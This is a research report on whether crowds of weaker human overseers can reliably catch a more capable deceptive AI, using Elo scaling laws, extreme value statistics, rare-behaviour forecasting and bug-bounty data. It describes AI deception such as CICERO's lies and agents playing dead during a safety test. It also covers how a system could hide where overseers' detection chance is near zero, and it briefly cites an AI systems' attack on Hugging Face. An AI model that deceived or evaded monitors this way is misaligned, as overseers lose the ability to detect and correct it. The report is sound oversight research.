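# Can many weaker human overseers reliably catch one more capable deceptive system?

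## The question and a simple model of it

People oversee an AI system by examining what it does, and how its developer trained it, to find behaviour they would not accept if they knew of it. This gets harder as the system becomes better than its overseers at the work they are checking. Leading AI models now outperform most people at many tasks and produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. By its account, even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

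*Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as attempts to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Much of this research is on better procedures, such as a debate between two AI systems with a weaker judge. Another approach is to add people. One person may miss a well-hidden deception, but if a hundred people check separately, perhaps at least one will catch it, even if the deception would fool almost any of them alone.

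Developers have begun to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. These are small groups on short visits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay with much less access than an employee has.

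### Deception, capability and reliability

In this report, the deceiver is the more capable system that is hiding something, and the searchers, or overseers, are the people who examine it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to promote some outcome other than truth. An honest error, such as a chatbot inventing a reference, also leaves someone with a false belief, but it doesn't serve any outcome. Deceptive falsehoods form a pattern, and the outcome they promote explains it.

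Their clearest example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances, and trained to be largely honest. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that the attack could go ahead. It is open to dispute whether CICERO had beliefs or intentions in the human sense, but the definition does not require them. It requires only that the behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and is explained by some outcome other than the truth.

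An auditor who reads a random tenth of an honest system's output gets a fair estimate of how often it errs. The auditor can learn very little from the same sample if the system behaves differently when watched. Park and colleagues cite an early case from digital evolution experiments, in which AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test designed to eliminate faster-replicating variants.

"More capable" needs a measure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow one from chess, the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. They set a usually weaker Guard against a stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it, and the Guard's chance of winning is

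1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. Equal players win half the time each. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues rate general ability separately from skill at a particular game of hiding or catching, and the two ratings can differ a good deal. They calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for chains in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. The calculated success rate was 51.7% when the overseer judged a debate; 13.5% in the party game Mafia, where villagers must identify a hidden killer; 10.0% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in a computer program; and 9.4% in a simulated escape. So a system can be far ahead of people in general ability but only somewhat ahead at hiding things from them. Here, "more capable" refers to the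 gap in hiding and catching, and means that any one searcher will usually lose to the deceiver.

The same paper cites industries that set numerical standards for reliability. United States rules require aircraft to stay below one fatality per 100,000 hours and nuclear reactors below one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. Nobody has agreed on such a figure for AI deception, but "reliably" has to mean something similar: a failure rate low enough for the harm at stake, against a system that is trying not to be caught, without so many false alarms that people start ignoring them.

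### The searcher model

Suppose that each searcher's performance on a given case is a random draw, affected by skill, luck, attention and which idea came first. The bar for finding the hidden thing is the minimum performance needed, measured in standard deviations above the average searcher. If performance follows the normal curve, a bar of 1.28 standard deviations gives each searcher a 10% chance of finding it.

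Now take twenty such searchers who work independently. Each misses with probability 0.9, and all twenty miss with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12%. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Nobody in this crowd is any good at the task, and the crowd still finds the hidden thing seven times in eight.

The idea is old in psychology. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) reexamined a study from about twenty years earlier that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. The study's author had attributed the groups' advantage to discussion within the group, but Lorge and Solomon showed that ability alone could account for the data. Hoppe restates their model in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* as the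 claim that a group is more likely to solve a problem simply because it has more people.

Real groups can fall well short of the formula. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, people answered 56.3% of problems correctly alone and 73.7% in groups. If three people with the solo score worked independently, at least one of them would find the answer about 92% of the time. Perhaps the hard problems were hard for everybody, or perhaps some groups talked themselves out of a right answer. The averages don't show which explanation is correct, but either problem would make a group of overseers less reliable than the formula predicts.

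In this model, every 400 Elo points added to the deceiver's advantage at the search itself multiplies the number of searchers needed by roughly ten. At a gap of 400 points, each searcher has the roughly 9% chance already mentioned, close to the worked example. At 800 points the chance is 1%, and twenty independent searchers succeed only 18% of the time. A 99% chance of success requires 49 searchers at a gap of 400 points, 463 at 800 and about 4,600 at 1,200. These figures depend heavily on the Elo formula's assumption about how often a much weaker player beats a stronger one, and a different assumption would give very different numbers.

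### Three ways to use a crowd

The 88% figure assumes that the twenty searchers are used as best of many, in which one member's success counts as success for all. Pooling instead combines everyone's judgment by a vote or an average, so nineteen searchers who saw nothing can outweigh the one who found something. Under a quorum rule, an alarm counts only if at least *k* of the *n* searchers raise it. Best of many is a quorum of one, and a simple majority vote is a quorum of just over half.

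The practical difference between these rules comes from false alarms, which are reports of deception where there is none. Suppose each of the twenty searchers independently has a 10% chance of flagging a deceptive system and a 5% chance of flagging an honest one.

| Rule for 20 searchers | Alarm when the system deceives | Alarm when it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Any one searcher (best of many) | 88% | 64% |
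| At least two (quorum) | 61% | 26% |
| At least eleven (pooling by majority vote) | less than one in a million | less than one in a billion |

Best of many catches most deceivers and also accuses nearly two honest systems in three. The majority vote accuses nobody, guilty or not.

Weak judges can do better than this table suggests if there are enough of them. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large group of independent judges approaches perfect accuracy whenever the share of votes required for an alarm lies between each member's false-alarm rate and detection rate. The paper disputes a common reading of Condorcet's jury theorem, on which a group should vote only when its members are right more than half the time, because that reading overlooks the difference between misses and false alarms.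 In our example, the required share must lie between 5% and 10%. Twenty searchers are too few for this to work, but a thousand with a quorum of 75 would catch over 99% of deceivers and wrongly accuse fewer than one honest system in a thousand.

Pooling has also succeeded, mostly where every member sees part of the evidence. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, groups of radiologists who combined their readings found more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than their best member, though the gains levelled off at about nine readers.

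### The optimistic argument in five premises

The claim that numbers can make up for ability is really several claims at once, and each could fail without the others.

1. Someone in the crowd clears the bar. This depends on how high the bar is and how quickly very good performances become rare, which is the subject of extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

2. The searchers do not all fail together. The exponent of twenty in the worked example counts independent attempts, and searchers with correlated errors, who tend to miss the same things, supply fewer of those than their headcount suggests. Evaluators seem alert to this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations with differing expertise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers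 worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Such conversations, she said, help outsiders find their blind spots.

3. One catch, made in time, is enough. Suppose a system hides ten separate things and the crowd has an independent 88% chance at each. The searchers will almost certainly find at least one, but they will find all ten only about 27% of the time. If a single find leads the developer to withdraw or retrain the whole system, the first figure is the one that matters. If the developer merely patches what turned up, it is the second. Timing can spoil the premise too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the 2026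 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

4. People can tell a true catch from a false alarm. This varies with the kind of evidence. *The more the merrier*, a study of groups whose members do not interact, used two problems that were about equally hard to solve; *The more the merrier* reports that 88% of the people who had failed at one of them accepted a correct solution when they saw it, against 36% for the other. A crowd with one solver in it would usually profit from that solver on the first problem and often waste the find on the second. Secrecy can have a similar effect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dealt with the pace of research and not with deception, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,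 so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

5. The deceiver cannot fit its hiding to the crowd. A disease does not arrange itself on a scan so as to escape the particular radiologists on duty. A capable system that knows how its overseers search might do something like that.

Optimists can point to an asymmetry in the contest. The deceiver has to get past every searcher, on every occasion, while the searchers need one success between them. A good find also outlasts the finder, since an input that triggers the hidden behaviour is evidence anyone with access can reproduce. Nor does general ability turn neatly into ability to hide. When Engels and colleagues had models play Mafia, skill at detection rose faster with general ability than skill at deception did. In their programming game the stronger models wrote more hidden flaws that worked, but a working flaw from a strong model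 was no likelier to slip past the Guard than one from a weak model. (Those were models available in 2025, and the flaws were often obvious to humans.)

A pessimist would question the 10% in the worked example, which treats it as a fact about the searchers even though it partly depends on the deceiver. A system that understands its overseers well enough can look for a hiding place where every searcher's chance is zero or close to it. If the chance is zero, adding searchers doesn't help, since 1 − 1^20 and 1 − 1^20,000 are both zero. Park and colleagues quote an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Engels and colleagues found that oversight success rates, already low in three of four games, fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

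## How far the best of many searchers rises above the average

If the hidden thing stays where it is and the searchers work independently, the group succeeds whenever its best member is good enough to find it. Extreme value theory gives a fairly complete account of how good the best of *n* searchers is likely to be, provided we know how rare very good performances are.

Write F(g) for the share of searchers who fall short of a bar at height g. All *n* of them fall short with probability F(g)^n; the 0.9^20 for twenty searchers was one case of this. Large crowds and high bars allow a shortcut, which Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives in exact form as a limit. Multiply the size of the crowd by one searcher's chance of success to get

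λ = n(1 − F(g)),

the average number of searchers who clear the bar. The chance that nobody clears it is then about e^(−λ). If one success is the average, the crowd fails about 37% of the time. An even chance of success takes an average of 0.69 successes (the natural logarithm of 2), and a 99% chance takes 4.6.

### Bounded, thin and heavy tails

The rest depends on how fast one searcher's chance of clearing the bar, 1 − F(g), shrinks as the bar rises. For large crowds, nearly every way it can shrink leads to one of three patterns. Fisher and Tippett identified these patterns in 1928, and Gnedenko proved in 1943 that there are no others.

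The theorem, in the form given by Weisstein, in *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem*, concerns M_n, the largest of *n* independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that there are constants a_n > 0 and b_n such that, as *n* grows,

P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → G(x),

where G is a real spread of values and not a single point. Then G must be one of the curves below, give or take a shift and a change of scale. The constant b_n follows the maximum upwards and a_n adjusts the units, so that only the shape is left.

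| Tail | Name of the limit | G(x) | Effect of a crowd *m* times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α) for x ≤ 0 | Divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by m^(1/α) |
| Thin | Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | Adds ln m |
| Heavy | Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0 | Multiplies the best by m^(1/α) |

The last column also shows why there are only three kinds of limiting curve. If we split a large crowd into *m* equal groups and take the best searcher from each, the best of those is also the best in the whole crowd. The limiting curve must therefore keep its shape when we take the best of *m* independent draws from it. Only three kinds of curve do this: those that shift, those that stretch, and those that close in on a ceiling.

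The familiar distributions have such a limit, though some others do not. According to the online encyclopaedia MathWorld, the normal and exponential distributions lead to the Gumbel curve, and power laws lead to the Fréchet. Distributions with a highest possible value usually lead to the Weibull.

### What the normal curve implies

If searchers' performances follow the normal curve, the best of *n* is on average roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This grows very slowly with *n*, and at realistic crowd sizes the formula overestimates the gap. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the exact averages for the best of *n* and urged people to stop using the approximation unless *n* is "fantastically large".

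| Searchers | Expected best (standard deviations above average) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

An error of 0.4 standard deviations matters, because a crowd of 10,000 reaches 4.29 only about one time in twelve. A formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, matches every expected best in the table to within 0.01. The logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 10 searchers to 100 raises the expected best by almost one standard deviation, but according to DasGupta and colleagues' figures, going from 100 million to a billion raises it by 0.38.

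An overseer would usually start from the bar, g, and ask how many searchers it takes for at least one to clear it. The shortcut gives n ≈ ln 2 / (1 − Φ(g)) for an even chance, where Φ is F for the standard normal distribution. Replacing ln 2 with ln 100 gives the number for a 99% chance.

| Bar (standard deviations) | One searcher's chance | Crowd for an even chance | Crowd for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
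| 2 | 1 in 44 | 30 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 510 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 22,000 | 145,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.4 million | 16 million |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 700 million | 4.7 billion |

Raising the bar from 2 to 3 standard deviations multiplies the number of searchers needed by about 17, and the next three steps multiply it by about 43, 110 and 290. The factor grows because the height of the normal curve falls as e^(−g²/2), so a step from g to g + 1 multiplies the number by roughly e^(g+½) · (g+1)/g. A company could hire enough people for a bar of 3, but a bar of 4 would take the population of a small city, and a reliable search at 6 would take more than half of humanity.

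The crowds calculated from Elo ratings grew only tenfold per 400 points because, under that formula, a weak player's chance of an upset falls exponentially with the gap. Suppose instead that performance follows a normal curve, with the same 9% chance at a gap of 400 points, and that the bar a searcher must clear rises in proportion to the gap. A 99% chance of success then takes about 1,200 searchers at 800 points, compared with 463 under the Elo formula, and about 149,000 at 1,200 points, compared with 4,600. Exponential and normal tails are both thin and share the Gumbel limit, so knowing which of the three families applies is not enough to determine how many searchers are needed.

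The best result also varies a good deal by luck. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but Grossmann calculates that in 95% of cases it falls between 2.68 and 4.05. A crowd of 1,000 is almost certain to exceed a threshold of 2.5 and has a 74% chance of exceeding 3, but the chance drops to 21% at 3.5 and 3% at 4. A crowd can therefore go from dependable to nearly useless when the threshold rises by 1.5 standard deviations, which is a narrow margin if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

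Correlated errors would make the crowd do worse than this. Other kinds of dependence cannot raise the expected best of n normal draws above √(2 ln n), which Nobel notes is an upper limit even when the draws are not independent.

### Heavy tails and ceilings

The billions in the table come from assuming a normal curve, which makes extreme performances very rare. If the tail instead follows a power law, so that the share of searchers above a level g falls as g^(−α), then the best of *n* grows as n^(1/α). With α = 3, a thousand times as many searchers produce a best performance ten times as high.

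For a direct comparison, take Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with a power-law tail of α = 3, and give it the same average and standard deviation as the normal curve. The crowd for an even chance is then:

- 34 searchers for a bar at 2, against 30 under the normal curve
- 100 at 3, against 510
- 225 at 4, against 22,000
- 430 at 5, against 2.4 million
- 730 at 6, against 700 million

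The normal curve puts slightly more searchers above a bar of 2 than the heavy-tailed curve does. Someone who tested fifty searchers would see about one result above that bar under either curve, and could not tell from that whether clearing a bar of 6 would take enough people to fill a lecture hall or a continent. The performances that would settle the question are too rare to turn up in a test of fifty people. The lopsided output of bug hunters hints that some kinds of searching have heavy tails, though output over a career differs from performance on a single case.

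A bounded tail has the opposite effect. Suppose that performances are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, with the same average and standard deviation as before. The highest value is then 1.73 standard deviations above average. The expected best is 1.42 for ten searchers, 1.70 for a hundred and just under 1.73 for a thousand. Nobel gives the general result that the maximum approaches the highest possible value and never passes it. No number of searchers will therefore reach 1.8. This ceiling would be hard to notice with ten searchers, since the expected best is 1.54 under the normal curve and 1.42 under the bounded one. In oversight, a ceiling might come from a fixed number of hours per case, or from records that no searcher has permission to open. More time or wider access would then raise the ceiling, which adding searchers could not do.

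The shape of the tail also depends on the scale used to score searchers. If one analyst counts the flaws each searcher finds and another takes the logarithm of that count, the first may see a heavy tail and the second a thin one in the same people. Changing the scale does not change anyone's chance of catching a particular deception. How quickly that chance falls as the deceiver improves is what matters for oversight, and measuring it would require testing the same searchers against deceivers of several strengths.

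### Why a varied crowd can beat a better one

For a crowd with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is μ + σ·m, where m is the figure from the first table of crowd sizes. With 1,000 searchers, m is 3.24, so adding one unit to σ raises the expected best more than three times as much as adding one unit to μ.

If the bar stands at 4 and the searchers' performances follow a normal curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, it takes about 22,000 searchers to have an even chance that at least one clears it. Training that raises everyone's performance by half a standard deviation cuts the number to about 3,000. A group whose average is 0.5 lower than the original group's, but whose standard deviation is 1.5, needs only about 510 people, because the bar is then 4.5 units above their average, or three of their own standard deviations. This swap would hurt if the bar stood below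 1, so the greater variety helps only when the task is too hard for most of the searchers.

This suggests recruiting people who would approach the problem in unusual ways, even if their average score is somewhat lower. Research on InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' scientific problems to outside solvers, provides some evidence for this. Jeppesen and Lakhani found that solvers there were more likely to succeed the further the problem was from their own field. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) cites this result in support of wide entry.

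### What innovation contests show about larger crowds

Firms that run contests for new ideas face much the same choice as an organiser of searchers, and economists have studied these contests with the same mathematics. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, observe that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones. A sales department would prefer the opposite, because it adds up everyone's results. Searching for one hidden deception resembles the research department's problem, at least if people can recognise the outstanding result.

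Terwiesch and Xu build on a model by Dahan and Mendelson (2001) in which a developer tests several designs in parallel and keeps the best, weighing the expected improvement from more tests against their cost. In the simplest version, where the designs' values follow a Gumbel distribution with scale β, the expected best of *n* rises as β ln n. The *n*th test therefore adds about β/n. If each test costs c, testing is worthwhile until β/n falls to c, which gives n = β/c. Doubling the spread of outcomes or halving the cost per test doubles the number of tests worth running. A heavier tail justifies even more tests.

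People, unlike product tests, can react to the number of contestants. Each extra contestant makes everyone else less likely to win the prize, and so gives them less reason to try. Earlier economists had concluded from this that an organiser should restrict entry, in some models to just two contestants. Terwiesch and Xu agree that effort falls, but argue that the greater variety of solutions can offset the loss and sometimes outweigh it. To explain when, they divide a solver's result into expertise, effort and a random element. A routine engineering job has almost no random element, so an extra solver adds little except a chance of greater expertise. When nobody can predict which approach will work, each extra solver also adds another chance of an unusually good result.

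Boudreau and colleagues tested this trade-off using 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve the same problems within a time limit. TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and each "contest" in the data is one room competing on one problem. The rooms varied in size, partly because some registrants didn't show up. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, adjusting for differences in the contestants' past ratings.

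Each additional rival lowered the average score in the room by 4.63 points, from a typical level of about 283. It lowered the best score by only 0.88 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, because another chance at a high score roughly offset the loss of effort.

The type of problem made a large difference. TopCoder's staff label each problem with the areas of knowledge it draws on, and problems from a single area tend to have a standard method. On one of these, about stacking playing cards into a bridge, 82% of submissions were correct. Another problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it wrote a program that passed the tests.

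| Change per added rival (points) | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one area | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Problems from several areas | −2.32 | +2.19 |

Going from 15 people to 20 would thus lower the best score by about 27 points on a standard problem and raise it by about 11 on a mixed one. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, so there is convincing evidence that extra entrants are more useful on the uncertain, mixed problems. The evidence that they improve the best result on those problems is only tentative, because the gain of 2.19 points per person is the sum of two estimates, −5.46 and +7.65, with standard errors of 2.44 and 3.10.

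The crowds were also small. Ninety-nine per cent of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, and over that range the expected best of the draws from a normal distribution rises by only 0.13 standard deviations. TopCoder caps the points for each problem, so a brilliant solution cannot score far above a very good one. Both features would hide much of the benefit of a larger crowd, if there is one. They also mean that we cannot infer from this study what happens between a hundred searchers and ten thousand.

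The best result from a group depends on how its strongest members respond to a larger field, and here the evidence is more encouraging. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2013), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, followed 2,796 contestants through 774 TopCoder contests with random assignment to rooms. Most contestants did worse as rivals joined, but the most skilled did better. They suggest that a top contestant can beat a weak field without much effort, and that a larger field is more likely to include a rival strong enough to make them try harder. Overseers on a salary are not competing for a single prize, so these effects may not be as strong for them. An overseer who knows that ninety-nine colleagues are checking the same system could still decide that a careful check is not worth the effort.

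### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they try to predict rare bad behaviour. A model may behave well in a thousand test conversations and badly once in a million, and a popular model has billions of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict the rare cases from the common ones. Each query corresponds to a searcher, its chance of drawing out the unwanted behaviour corresponds to the searcher's performance, and the query most likely to draw it out corresponds to the best searcher.

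Jones and colleagues gave each query a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the model responds with the behaviour in question. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls almost linearly as ψ rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores and extrapolated from that.

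The researchers' main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The ten-point line was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the normal curve. Most of the line's predictions were closer than its average, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the truth. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the share was 86%.

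The normal curve also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-point line. When Jones and colleagues predicted how *often* queries would pass a given danger level, the normal curve was wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, and the line by a factor of six or seven. Both methods used the same test set. The normal curve did badly because the mass of ordinary queries determined its shape, and those queries carry little information about extreme ones.

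An organisation could forecast its own searchers in the same way. It would plant deceptions in test systems, record how well several hundred people found them, and extend a line through the ten best results to forecast the best searcher among many thousands. However, an overestimate, which makes a developer too cautious when forecasting the worst query, would make an overseer too confident in its best searcher. The ten-point line overestimated about two times in three. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues also found that the overestimate grew the further ahead they forecast.

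One weakness of their method is that measuring p directly would take thousands of runs per query, so they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the overall probability of a harmful answer instead. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

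Angell and colleagues found that the small open models they studied would give harmful answers to many requests if asked enough times. They put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but over 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Innocent-looking changes of wording also made a difference, and one raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A searcher who tried only the original wording would probably have concluded that the model was safe on that question.

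Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case among unseen queries by applying the searcher formula to queries instead of people, as 1 − F(τ)^n, where τ is a danger level. They describe the predictions as reliable and show them in a graph, but give no error figure to compare with those of Jones and colleagues. Their test was also easier. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to predict the other 70%, so versions of the same request would normally appear in both sets. They forecast little more than twice beyond their sample, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast up to a thousand times beyond their test sets. Both teams assume that future queries resemble past ones, which is reasonable for ordinary use but much less so for an opponent who adapts.

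Jones and colleagues also compared many attempts by a weaker model with fewer attempts by a stronger one. A tester with a fixed budget could generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or far fewer with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an assumed 10 to 100 times the price. The researchers forecast which model would find the more effective attack, and were right for 63% of 223 combinations of budget and price. Always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. Where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

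In one of their examples, Haiku beat Sonnet by making ten times as many attacks, even though Sonnet's attacks were better. But each tenfold increase in both models' attacks raises Sonnet's best score by more than Haiku's, so Sonnet will eventually overtake Haiku if the fitted trends continue.

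## What bug bounties and public code review show

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in an organisation's software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, ran a forerunner in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), and Google, Microsoft, Intel and Facebook later set up their own.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe how Google's bug bounty programme works. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which rise with the potential damage from a flaw and the importance of the affected system. Anyone may look for flaws and report them. Google's engineers assess each report, combine those with the same underlying cause, pass real flaws to the team that can fix them, and decide the payment. Most reports come to nothing. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.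 Other organisations often hire a platform such as HackerOne to run their programmes.

A bug bounty needs only one of its many participants to find a flaw, and the company doesn't have to trust that person, because its own engineers can reproduce the flaw.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, relies on a looser version of the same idea, usually without the money. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to one of them. This is the first premise of the optimistic argument, that someone in the crowd is capable enough to find the problem, applied to code.

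Most bugs are accidents, so a crowd should find them more easily than it would find a deception designed to escape notice. Where crowds have missed accidental flaws for years, optimists about oversight need to explain why crowds would do better against deliberate deception.

### How finds grow with the number of hunters

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested Raymond's claim on 35 public HackerOne programmes, using records of rewards paid up to February 2016. Across programmes, the number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each new researcher sets off a cascade of finds and attracts others.

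This supports Raymond less than it seems to. A company with very flawed software and generous rewards will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find, so the numbers of researchers and finds would rise together even if extra researchers added little. The records also list only rewards, so they seem to leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If every researcher counted has at least one find, the number of finds must rise with the number of researchers. An overseer may also care about one particular problem, which can stay hidden while the total number of finds rises.

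Bug finds are spread very unevenly among researchers. Within a programme, the share of researchers with more than *x* finds falls as x^(−1.63), so for every 43 researchers who pass some number of finds, about one passes ten times that number. With this power-law tail, ten times as many researchers should raise the top researcher's count about fourfold. Total finds rise more than twelvefold, so the top researcher's share falls to about a third of its earlier level. This fits the conclusion of Maillart and colleagues that no single researcher can find most of the bugs in a programme.

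They also report an upper limit on how many bugs one person finds in one programme, but their preprint gives it as about 40 in the text and about 400 in a figure caption. If the fitted curve held at these higher counts, roughly one in 400 researchers would find more than 40 bugs, and one in 17,000 would find more than 400. A limit of about 400 would therefore be detectable only in a very large dataset.

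After a bug bounty programme opens, bug discoveries surge for a few weeks and then decline as about t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. By week 32, the weekly rate is a quarter of the first week's. The decline is so slow that the search is never finished. If the curve holds, a programme finds about half as many bugs in its second year as in its first. Programmes vary, and Twitter's found bugs at an almost constant rate.

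Part of the decline happens because hunters leave. For one person in one programme, total reward grows as k^1.40 with the number of finds *k*, but the probability of making *k* finds falls as k^(−1.85), so the expected payoff falls as k^(−0.45). Across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore have a financial reason to move to new programmes, and they do, as shown by the drop in reports to existing programmes in months when more new ones opened.

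Maillart and colleagues think that each person brings particular skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then struggles to find more. They advise organisers to focus more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who have already done well. An AI developer could likewise rotate the people who examine its systems, although a new evaluator may need much longer to get to know a frontier model than a bug hunter needs with a website.

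### Many finds and difficult finds

The exponent of 1.63 describes how many flaws people find, which is a poor guide to how difficult a flaw they could find. It is therefore weak evidence that oversight by a crowd would work, even though a modest crowd can meet a very high bar if searchers' performance has a heavy tail.

Suppose a program has thousands of easy flaws and one hard one. Everyone finds easy flaws at the same rate, one every ten hours, and nobody can find the hard one, however many people search. If a few people search for a thousand hours while most search for a day or two, the number of finds per person will have a long tail, entirely because of the difference in hours. Tools can have a similar effect. Someone who writes a script to detect one kind of mistake can run it on a hundred websites and collect a hundred rewards for a single idea.

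Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) summarises *Fixing a Hole*, a study of the labour market for bugs, as showing that a few hunters seem to submit both the most reports and the highest-quality ones. We would expect this if ability had a heavy tail, but also if full-time hunters spent longer on everything.

The most skilled searchers may be missing from the data. Exploit brokers buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them. Wang and colleagues note that these brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, though only for a narrow range of flaws.

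To learn how ability is distributed among reviewers, we would need to know how many people examined the code around a particular flaw and missed it. Bounty programmes don't record this, because hunters who find nothing don't submit a report.

### What higher rewards bring in

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the flaws found in the eighteen months before the change with those found in the six months after. Tier 0 finds rose from six in the first period (0.33 a month) to twenty in the second (3.33 a month). Finds from reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. Total finds rose proportionally much less, from about 37 a month to about 50. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment brings in only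 about 20% more flaws overall.

The counts in the highest categories are small, and Google complicated the comparison by launching a separate programme for its cloud products that October. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the total no longer increased, but Tier 0 and exceptional finds still did.

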